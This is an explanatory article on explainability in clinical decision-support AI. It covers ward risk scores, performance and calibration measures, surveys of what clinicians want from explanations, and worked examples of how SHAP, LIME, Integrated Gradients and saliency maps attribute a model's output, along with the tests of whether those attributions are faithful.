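# What clinicians need to understand about AI recommendations: explainability in clinical decision support

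## Clinical decision-support AI and the kinds of explanation it can give

Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations to inform decisions about care. Hospitals have used it for decades, mostly in forms that few people would call artificial intelligence. Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from the records of many past patients. That rule can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Explainability is the extent to which a clinician can find out why such a tool produced a particular output.

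### From reminders to language models

The oldest tools apply rules that people wrote. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines. It can also catch omissions. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, gives the example of a joint replacement patient with no order for blood clot prevention. Alerts like these need little explanation because each one shows the problem that triggered it.

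Risk scores express the risk of a future event as a number. On hospital wards, early warning scores identify patients who are about to get worse. The National Health Service in England uses one called NEWS2, which staff calculate from vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. It leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out. Machine-learning scores use far more inputs. Image-reading systems mark or classify what looks like disease on an X-ray, scan or tissue slide.

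The newest systems are large language models, which learn from text and give both their answers and their stated reasons in prose. They only sometimes fit the definition of decision support. A chatbot fits it when a doctor enters a patient's kidney function and asks what to prescribe, but is only being used as a reference when the doctor asks for the usual dose of an antibiotic.

### How widely clinicians use it

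This overlap makes the usage figures hard to interpret. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026, and its summary, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), reports that 49% use AI for work. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, according to Business Standard, with 19% in the United States, 21% in the United Kingdom and 54% in Japan. On those figures, at least one clinician in ten uses AI at work but does not call AI tools trustworthy.

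Much of the AI use behind that 49% is not decision support. Among clinicians who use AI, 56% frequently or always use general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% frequently or always use tools made for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that doctors use the clinical tools mainly for decisions and for second opinions on complex cases, while nurses use them mainly for monitoring patients and for care decisions.

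In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, conducted in early 2026, 72% of US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice and 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Growth has been fastest among tools that answer clinical questions. Monthly users of one such tool, OpenEvidence, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. These figures come from the platform's own logs, so they don't depend on doctors accurately reporting their own use. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

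### A patient at 50%

An invented example helps illustrate the main distinctions. A 71-year-old woman is on a medical ward with pneumonia. Her breathing rate has risen to 24 a minute and her pulse to 108, and she now needs supplementary oxygen. Her lactate, a blood marker that often rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 2.6, which is above the normal range. The ward's machine-learning system shows a 50% risk that she will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Her doctor, who had planned to see her again in the evening, sees the number and asks why the system gave it.

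One kind of explanation gives system-level information about a tool, such as its purpose, the data behind it and its measured performance. For example, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago between 2016 and 2022. The network uses 55 measurements and personal characteristics to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Facts like these help a doctor judge whether the tool deserves attention on their ward, but they are the same for every patient.

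The other kind of explanation, a case-level explanation, is an account of why the tool gave this output for this patient. For example, her oxygen requirement and lactate may have influenced it more than her age. Researchers usually call such explanations "local" and contrast them with "global" ones. *Explainable AI needs formalization* defines the difference mathematically. A global method gives each input, such as age, one importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives a score that also depends on the patient. Other authors use "global" more loosely. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, apply it to facts about a model's architecture and overall performance, which is closer to system-level information. Clinicians ask mostly about the individual case, according to the studies collected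 in *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*.

### Intelligible models and black boxes

How the doctor gets a case-level explanation depends on the model. An intelligible model is simple enough that a person can read how each input affects the output. In NEWS2, for example, her breathing rate scores two points, her pulse one and the supplementary oxygen two, for a total of five if her other vital signs are normal. The doctor can check the sum in a few seconds and see what the score leaves out, including the lactate. Regression formulas and small decision trees can be similarly readable.

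A black-box model is one where people cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output, usually because the model is too complex. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care* puts neural networks in this group, along with methods that combine many decision trees. Even a simple model is a black box to clinicians if its formula is secret. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a ward score called the Epic Deterioration Index, and *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that the details of its structure, parameters and training were not public.

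When a model is a black box, the reasons for its output have to come from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. The prediction and the explanation can each be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and plausible if it sounds right to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. A doctor can judge plausibility quite well but usually has no way to judge faithfulness.

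### The forms an explanation takes

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. For the 71-year-old, the result might be a short list ranking oxygen first, then lactate, then breathing rate. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the oxygen setting at 25.8 hours after admission raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average reading did. This statement is precise, but perhaps few doctors would find it natural.

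A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown as a heat map over the regions that influenced the output. If a tool classified a patient's chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, the map might colour the lower part of the right lung.

Some systems retrieve similar past cases, such as five earlier patients with readings like the current patient's, and show their outcomes. Doctors already reason this way from their own experience. Deciding which cases are similar is difficult because two patients can match on every recorded measurement and differ in something that nobody recorded.

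A counterfactual explanation describes what would change the result. Brown and colleagues give an example in which a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less oxygen and a higher blood pressure would together take a patient out of the top 5% of risk. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may find this form especially useful, because it resembles the way a person would argue for a conclusion. It is also easy to mistake for a guide to treatment, when it only describes how the model calculates risk. Turning down the patient's oxygen might well lower her risk score, but it could kill her.

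Brown and colleagues also tested rules, which list conditions sufficient to keep a prediction unchanged. One rule combined a lactate above 1.4, raised breathing and heart rates, and supplemental oxygen. While those conditions held, changes to the other readings were unlikely to move the patient out of the high-risk group.

Language models have made written explanations common. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of systems that link several AI agents, found that every system explained itself in text, typically as step-by-step reasoning, and that most added links to guidelines or research papers. Written explanations are the closest to what a colleague would offer, but their fluency is not evidence that they accurately describe how the system reached its recommendation.

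### Measuring performance

Much of the argument over explanation depends on how well a tool performs, which is often described with a few common measures. Suppose a hospital tries the ward system on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 deteriorate, and sets it to sound an alert when risk exceeds a chosen level. The alert sounds for 40 of the 50, so its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, is 80%. It stays silent for 855 of the 950 stable patients, so its specificity, the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent, is 90%. It also sounds for the other 95 stable patients, so staff must answer 135 alerts to find 40 deteriorating patients. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, is therefore only about 30%, even though sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high.

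Moving the alert level trades sensitivity against specificity. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all possible levels. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Suppose two patients who deteriorate have scores of 50% and 20%, and three who stay well have scores of 40%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each patient who deteriorates with each who stays well gives six pairs. The patient who deteriorates has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

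An AUC of 0.83 is close to what real ward scores achieve. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of these scores on 362,926 admissions at seven hospital campuses in one US health system. The six included the original NEWS, a published points score like NEWS2; eCARTv5, a machine-learning model built from many decision trees; and the Epic index. The researchers chose alert levels that gave the scores roughly the same sensitivity.

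| Score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | AUC overall | AUC, worst to best campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% | 0.829 | 0.784 to 0.870 |
| eCARTv5 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% | 0.895 | 0.866 to 0.931 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% | 0.808 | 0.727 to 0.856 |

The percentages are based on individual readings rather than patients, which is partly why so few alerts were right. Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so eCART's lead would be more convincing if a group with no stake in the product confirmed it.

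None of these measures covers calibration, the match between predicted risks and what happens. If 100 patients each get a prediction of 50%, about 50 of them should deteriorate. If only 20 do, the tool overestimates the risk, and a doctor who believes it will send too many people to intensive care. The AUC can't detect this because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment, and recommends judging a model mainly on ranking, calibration and whether using it leads to better decisions. Calibration is hardest to check for high predictions. In the study by Edelson and colleagues, patients deteriorated at any point in only 4.6% of admissions, so few patients are likely to get a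 well-founded 50%, and a hospital may need a long time to collect enough of them.

Validation means testing a model on patients whose data its developers did not use to build it. These are often other patients from the same hospital. Testing at another hospital shows how the model performs with different patients, staffing and laboratory practices, which more data from the original hospital cannot show. At one of the seven campuses, where the patients were oldest (a median age of 73) and most likely to die, all three scores in the table had their worst AUC. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.727 there, compared with 0.808 overall, so a doctor at that hospital who knew only the overall figure would overestimate how well the tool performed there.

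Figures from different studies also cannot be compared directly. eCARTv5 had an AUC of 0.834 in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* and 0.895 in the later comparison. The AUC for NEWS rose too, from 0.766 to 0.829, even though its formula had not changed. The patients were different, and the researchers counted readings differently.

### Three questions

Clinical decision-support AI now gives the doctor at the bedside a number, and it could give much more information. The dispute over how much more comes down to three questions.

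Doctors may differ on what counts as an adequate explanation. One might be satisfied with a ranked list of inputs, while another might want to know how often the tool is wrong about similar patients. Some would argue that explanations of individual recommendations are unnecessary if the tool has been well validated.

The figures above give mixed evidence on whether explainable scores are less accurate. NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, was more accurate than Epic's secret score but clearly less accurate than eCARTv5.

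The goal of an explanation is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when it is wrong. An explanation could plausibly help a doctor do this, or it could increase automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. In the experiments that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations sometimes improved clinicians' performance, sometimes made no difference and occasionally made it worse.

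## What makes an explanation adequate for a clinician

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what the clinician wants to know. A doctor who asks why a tool put her patient's risk at 50% may be wondering what she overlooked, or she may doubt that the tool works for patients in their seventies.

### The questions clinicians ask

Six questions come up repeatedly in interviews and surveys. The answers below are invented, for the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia.

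| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for, and on whom did its developers test it? | It predicts death or intensive care within 24 hours. They tested it on adult ward patients at three other hospitals. |
| Which data did it use, and which were missing? | It used this morning's vital signs and lactate. It had no information about frailty. |
| Why this patient? | Her oxygen requirement and lactate raised the score most. |
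| How reliable is it for patients like her? | Of every 100 patients over 70 with scores near 50%, about 40 deteriorated. |
| What would change the output? | With a normal lactate, her score would be 35%. |
| What should I do next? | Repeat the lactate and ask the intensive care team to see her. |

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2019) surveyed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine, who wanted to see which inputs drove a prediction and how certain it was. In *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the tool's strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do well, much as they would want to know a colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion. This seems to conflict with the finding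 that clinicians ask mostly about the individual case, but the difference may be because the pathologists were using the tool for the first time.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), a study at an HIV clinic in South Carolina. The researchers showed 16 staff, only four of them physicians, a mock-up of a tool that estimates the risk that treatment will stop controlling the virus. The staff talked through three illustrative patients at low, medium and high risk, and then gave interviews.

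Many clinicians looked first for the numbers they already use, the amount of virus in the blood and the count of the immune cells it attacks. One wanted to know how the tool defined and calculated failure. Another saw an entry for injection drug use in 2022 and asked how old the information was. Several said that housing, money and family support often decide whether a patient keeps taking the medicine, but the mock-up lacked much of this information. The mock-up also gave no time period for the risk, although a 67% risk over the next month calls for a different response from the same risk over ten years.

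The staff also wanted to know what to do. One clinician could already judge risk from the viral load and needed "something to intervene on". This clinician imagined a tool that split a patient's risk into shares for drug use, missed medicine and homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find housing. Reading a feature attribution this way is natural but risky. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a UK research hub, gives the example of a sepsis warning that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor, which tempts clinicians to build a causal story around it. Housing may well help the HIV patient, but the model could give weight to homelessness because homeless patients in its data more often missed appointments, so homelessness's share of the risk is not an estimate of how much housing would help.

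In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar interest in action among the clinicians. They wanted guidance on how to use and act on a tool's outputs within their existing work, while the experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance metrics.

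Clinicians do care about performance. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons for trust. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) report that psychologists at a Danish online clinic wanted continuing evaluation data. The trouble may be partly how experts present performance. A doctor can't tell from an AUC of 0.83 what to do with an alert, but "three in ten of these alerts are right" gives her some idea.

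### Why this and not that

Many why-questions are about why one outcome occurred rather than a particular alternative, and a contrastive explanation answers them. One clinician in the HIV study said they probably wouldn't open the explanation if they agreed with the AI, but would if they disagreed, to find out "why is the AI predictor saying this is high risk" when they would have said moderate or low.

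Wu and colleagues conclude that participants most often sought explanations when the AI's prediction diverged from their own knowledge. The evidence they present is thin, consisting mainly of one clinician's account. The idea is still plausible, because a doctor who expected a prediction of 50% and sees 50% has little to investigate.

Feature attributions already rely on a comparison, though often not the one the doctor has in mind. Brown and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which compares the model's prediction for each patient with its prediction for a reference patient and divides the difference among the inputs. They built the reference patient from the median readings of 100 randomly chosen admissions.

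Suppose the reference patient's risk is 5%. For the woman at 50%, the method might divide the 45-percentage-point difference into 20 for oxygen, 15 for lactate, 6 for breathing rate and 4 for pulse. Her doctor had seen the oxygen, breathing rate and pulse during rounds and expected a risk of about 35%, before the lactate result came back. If the contributions simply add up, lactate accounts for the whole difference between 35% and 50%. Lactate is only second on the list because the list, though correct, breaks down the difference from the reference patient's risk rather than from the risk the doctor expected.

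A tool could come closer to providing a comparison by asking for the doctor's own estimate first, which would take some time, or by letting her change an input and see how the score changes. Comparisons are easier to provide with images. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes CheXplain, a chest X-ray system whose designers included contrasting cases because physicians said they commonly compare normal and abnormal images.

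Physicians and patients may differ in how much they value contrast in an explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article from November, summarises a study that used clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. One possible reason is that patients want to know what they could change.

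*From Facts to Foils* (2025), which tested explanations of automated devices in buildings, also found that people's preferences depended on circumstances. They preferred causal explanations when time was short and valued counterfactual ones when they wanted control or something to act on. One causal explanation was that a meeting room door was locked because it was before 8:30. The automation itself locks the door, so explaining the system also explains the event. A risk score doesn't cause the illness it predicts, so explaining the score may not explain the illness.

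### Comparing explanations side by side

To find out which explanation format clinicians would choose, Brown and colleagues had 39 nurses and physicians compare attributions, counterfactuals and rules for five synthetic patients. Participants rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Their average agreement that the explanation increased their trust in the model's predictions was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding, both of the model and of the explanation itself.

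These are small differences on a five-point scale. When participants looked back after the last case, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. The preference for brevity was much clearer. Thirty of the 39 wanted only the few most important inputs in an attribution, and 32 of 38 wanted only the main conditions in a rule. Eighteen wanted to see several types of explanation together, which is hard to reconcile with the preference for brevity unless the extra ones are optional.

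Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. The researchers suggest this is because physicians can use explanations to reason about diagnosis and treatment, whereas nurses more often follow a protocol that an explanation is unlikely to change.

Participants had little reason to disagree with the model's predictions, because it rated all five patients as high risk and an expert clinician had confirmed that they looked high-risk. The design therefore leaves out cases where clinicians have good reason to disagree, which may be when an explanation matters most.

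### Five criteria

These studies and the purpose of decision support suggest five criteria for an adequate explanation. It should answer the clinician's question, accurately reflect how the model reached its recommendation, be usable in the time available, show its limits, and be open to checking.

An accurate answer to the wrong question can be worse than no answer, because the doctor may think her own question has been answered. A model that only predicts risk does not determine what she should do next. If she asks, the adequate response is to state that limit or point her to a guideline. Another list of inputs would encourage her to treat the largest contributor to the risk score as the problem to fix.

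Clinicians in these studies say little about faithfulness, perhaps because they take it for granted. It matters because a doctor uses the reasons to judge the output. Suppose the woman's score rose mainly because someone ordered a lactate test at three in the morning, which staff tend to do for patients who worry them, but the explanation lists the lactate value instead. The doctor agrees that 2.6 is high and accepts the score, having checked a reason that the model hardly used. Clinicians' approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful. In the HIV study, staff rated the mock-up's trustworthiness 3.88 out of 5 on average, although the researchers had told them that the displayed risk levels were not real predictions for those patients. Establishing faithfulness requires separate tests of the model and the explanation method.

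An explanation can inform a decision only if the clinician has time to read it. Participants in the study by Brown and colleagues spent an average of 48 minutes on a survey with 15 explanations, or about three minutes for each, including the questionnaires. A nurse answering an alarm may have a few seconds. But a short explanation can mislead if it omits many small contributions that add up to more than the ones it shows. The attributions in that study showed five to seven of the model's 55 inputs. It would help to show how much of the score the listed inputs account for.

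Showing a model's limits helps clinicians partly by guarding against error and partly by letting them combine its output with their own knowledge. Suppose the doctor can see that her patient is frail. If the model had no information about frailty, she has reason to think the risk is higher than 50%. If the model already included it, raising her estimate would count frailty twice. To tell which applies, she needs to know what went into the score. She also needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Kelly and colleagues report that the Danish psychologists valued plots showing the spread of the model's uncertainty, along with the features for and against each prediction. The psychologists would rely on the tool only for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview.

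Clinicians need to be able to check an explanation because they remain responsible for the decision. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), ten physicians foresaw risks in using AI for patient care but were unsure how their usual ways of limiting legal risk would need to change. A link from "lactate 2.6" to the timestamped laboratory result lets a doctor catch a wrong or outdated value in seconds, but to check the weight the model gave that value, she has to see how the tool behaves over many cases. The clinicians in Mingels's reanalysis did something like this by experimenting with systems in practice, and one participant in the HIV study wanted to use the tool in parallel with normal work before relying on it.

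Clinicians who checked everything would lose the time the tool saves. It seems reasonable for them to check more when the stakes are high or the output is surprising, so the information they need to do so should be available without filling the screen.

### Three clinicians who see "50%"

The criteria lead to different explanations for the same number, for example when an intensive-care nurse, a radiologist and a family doctor each see 50% on a screen.

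The nurse has heard an alarm, and her patient's risk of deteriorating in the next few hours is 50%. She wants to know whether the alarm is real and what to do first. "Oxygen requirement up from 40% to 60% since 2 a.m." is probably enough, because she can check it immediately by looking at the patient and the ventilator. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* that Australian intensive-care staff asked for short, optional explanations with some indication of certainty. The nurse should learn before her shift where the tool performs badly, since she has no time to read about it at the bedside.

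An AI tool estimates a 50% probability that a spot in the lung on a chest scan is cancer. The radiologist needs to know which spot, and why the tool suggests cancer rather than an old scar. A box around the spot and a sentence about its ragged edge would address both. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box combined with a written report above the other formats for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability.

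A clinician can see whether a spot on a scan has a ragged edge, but not whether the model used that feature. She would also want to know whether the model had access to earlier scans, because a spot that was there two years ago and has not grown is much less likely to be cancer.

Suppose a family doctor is treating a man with high blood pressure, and the tool recommends ramipril, giving it a 50% chance of bringing his pressure under control. She needs to know why it recommends ramipril rather than amlodipine, another common choice. A list of the inputs behind the 50% wouldn't tell her that, and the 50% means little without the same estimate for amlodipine. If amlodipine has a 48% chance, she should probably choose based on side effects.

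She also needs to know which medicines the tool took into account. The man buys ibuprofen without a prescription, so it isn't in his record, and taking it with ramipril can harm the kidneys. She has a few minutes to check his latest kidney results and open the relevant guideline.

The limits are hardest to show in the family doctor's case. If the 50% comes from past patients' records, doctors may have given ramipril mainly to people whose blood pressure was easier to control, which would make the drug look more effective than it is. An adequate explanation would make clear whether the comparison comes from a randomised trial or from patient records. The nurse's alarm doesn't have this problem because it only has to predict what will happen, whereas the family doctor needs to know what effect her choice would have.

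### The limits of asking clinicians

Most of this evidence is what clinicians say they want or find helpful, and they could be wrong about what helps them. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, 88% of the physicians agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested, so wanting an explanation evidently doesn't guarantee being able to use it to catch an error.

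The way researchers ask also affects the answer. Nearly all physicians in that survey said explanations mattered when asked about them on their own, but explainability ranked lower when Cadena-Yanez and colleagues compared it with validation and bias. Both results could be true of the same doctor. Doctors are also unlikely to ask for information they have never heard of, such as a model's calibration, even if they need it.

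The interview samples are small, and people who volunteer may have stronger views on AI than their colleagues. Larger samples would better show what information clinicians want, but testing whether it improves their decisions requires experiments in which they decide with and without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. It also recommends recording when clinicians override the tool and when they rely on it too much.

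## Whether an explanation describes what the model did

Saliency maps can be plausible without being faithful, like the list in the earlier example that named the lactate value when the model had mostly used the timing of the test. Suppose a tool classifies a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and its saliency map colours the lower right lung, where the radiologist can also see a shadow. The model may have relied on the shadow. Or it may have relied on a label that only portable X-ray machines print, because staff use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and the explanation method may tend to colour high-contrast areas. The radiologist would see the same map in both cases, but it would be faithful only in the first.

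A strange-looking map is ambiguous too. If it colours the label, either the model used the label or the method put the colour in the wrong place. Finding out which requires an experiment on the model, such as covering the label and checking whether the score changes.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust. The reasons language models write can be just as persuasive. For feature attributions and saliency maps, at least, the calculation is public, so people can work out what the result means.

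### How SHAP divides up a risk score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a common feature attribution method for tools that work from patient records. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the payoff.

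Suppose a simplified ward model uses only lactate and blood pressure, and the 71-year-old woman's blood pressure has now fallen. The model predicts a 10% risk when both readings are normal, 20% when only lactate is raised, 25% when only blood pressure is low, and 50% when both are abnormal, as hers are. Together, her two abnormal readings raise her predicted risk by 40 percentage points.

One way to divide the 40 points is to start at 10% and add the abnormal readings one at a time. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20% and gets 10 points. Blood pressure then raises the risk from 20% to 50% and gets 30 points. If blood pressure comes first, it gets 15 points and lactate gets 25. Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages the two. Lactate receives (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and blood pressure receives (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points, for a total of 40.

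Looking at the interaction gives the same result. On their own, the two readings add 10 and 15 points, or 25 in total. The other 15 points appear only when both readings are abnormal, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two readings.

For a model with n inputs, write v(S) for the risk it predicts when it knows only the inputs in the set S. The share of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

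where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds to the inputs already there. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs both fractions are 1/2, which gives the simple average above.

Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of adding up shares meets three conditions. The shares and the starting risk must sum to the model's prediction. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs, its share must not fall.

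The formula needs a prediction for every possible set of inputs. Two inputs can be combined into four sets, but the 55 inputs of the Chicago model described earlier can be combined into about 36 million billion. Software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

### What the shares do not mean

If the patient's blood pressure were normal and her lactate still raised, the model's score would fall from 50% to 20%, a drop of 30 points. A doctor could easily misread "blood pressure, 22.5 points" as the amount by which normal blood pressure would lower her risk, but it isn't even the amount by which the model's score would fall. Normal lactate alone would lower the score by 25 points. The two drops add up to 55 points, more than the whole rise, because each drop includes all 15 points of the interaction.

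The explanation is also not true of the patient, as in the earlier oxygen and housing examples. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that some of the correlations behind an explanation may even have arisen by chance in the training data.

The shares also depend on the baseline, as with Integrated Gradients. If the patient is compared with others who have low blood pressure, whose risk is 25%, lactate gets all 25 points of the difference and blood pressure gets none. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction for a group of past patients, so a hospital that used intensive care patients as its reference group would see different reasons from one that used ward patients.

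Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Low blood pressure and raised lactate often occur together, since poor circulation can cause both. To calculate lactate's share, the method has to estimate what the model would predict with her lactate but without her blood pressure, so it must use some other values in place of the missing blood pressure.

Suppose that of every 100 past patients, 80 had normal readings, 10 had only low blood pressure, and 10 had both low blood pressure and raised lactate. The average prediction is 15.5%, which leaves 34.5 percentage points to explain. The method can fill in the missing reading from all 100 patients, which treats the inputs as unrelated, or only from patients who share the known reading.

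| | Inputs treated as unrelated | Correlation taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction knowing neither reading | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Prediction knowing only that lactate is raised | 26% | 50% |
| Prediction knowing only that blood pressure is low | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Lactate's share | 16.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Blood pressure's share | 18 points | 11 points |

Blood pressure is the main reason in one column and lactate in the other. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP to account for correlation between inputs, but they also allow it to treat inputs as unrelated because this makes the calculation easier.

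If the method treats the inputs as unrelated, it relies on the model's prediction of 20% for a patient with raised lactate and normal blood pressure. None of the 100 past patients had that combination, so the prediction is a guess. Taking correlation into account avoids such combinations, but the method can then credit an input that the model never uses, if that input is correlated with one the model does use.

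Correlation between inputs can also make explanations unstable over time. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model retrained on a slightly different set of patients may rely more on one and less on the other. Its predictions would barely change, but the doctor might see a different main reason listed for the same kind of patient.

### How LIME differs

LIME, an older method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one patient and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. It creates many altered versions of the patient's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the predictions, giving more weight to versions closer to the original and usually applying a penalty that keeps the formula short.

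The two-input example has only four versions of the patient, because each reading is either her actual value or normal. If each reading that differs from hers halves a version's weight, and the penalty is left out, the best-fitting formula gives lactate 20 points and blood pressure 25. It predicts a risk of 48.3% for the woman herself, while the model predicted 50%.

The mismatch arises because a straight line cannot reproduce the interaction between the two readings. Different weights would give different coefficients, and Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights are a matter of judgment. They also show that a particular set of weights, with no penalty, produces the Shapley values. SHAP's arithmetic therefore has firmer guarantees, but the person who sets it up still has to choose the baseline and how to treat correlation.

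### How a saliency map works

An image has too many pixels for a ranked list, so attribution methods for images produce a map. The simplest maps use the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes as a pixel changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. Software can calculate the gradient for every pixel in a single pass backwards through the network, from the score to the image, and then colour the pixels with the largest values.

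The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, which is a weakness when the model is already confident. Suppose the score rises by 0.4 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays level as the pixel brightens to 1. At full brightness the gradient is zero, so the pixel is blank on the map even though it contributed 0.4 to the score.

Integrated Gradients, which Brown and colleagues used for their ward patients, corrects this. It starts from a baseline such as a black image and moves towards the real image in small steps. It then averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In this example the average gradient is 0.4 and the change is 1, so the pixel's score is 0.4.

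Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, calculates gradients at one of the network's last layers rather than at the pixels. Each position in that layer summarises a patch of the image, so the resulting heatmap shows broad areas of colour. It can highlight part of a lung but not trace the edge of a small nodule.

### Tests of saliency maps

A faithful saliency map should at least change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the learned values inside image-recognition networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so its maps should no longer look like the originals.

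Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient method that discards negative gradients, stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have explained anything about how the scans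 relate to the diagnoses.

The results for Integrated Gradients show why judging a saliency map by eye is unreliable. After the researchers scrambled several of the model's layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the prediction no longer matched those in the original map. The outline survived largely because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

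*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests prove, arguing that their results depend on the task. When a picture contains a single bird, a scrambled network and a good one may both produce a bird-shaped map because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images, and both it and the plain gradient passed the modified test. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method on one test, but it does not help the radiologist much, since she rarely knows in advance which object the model should be using.

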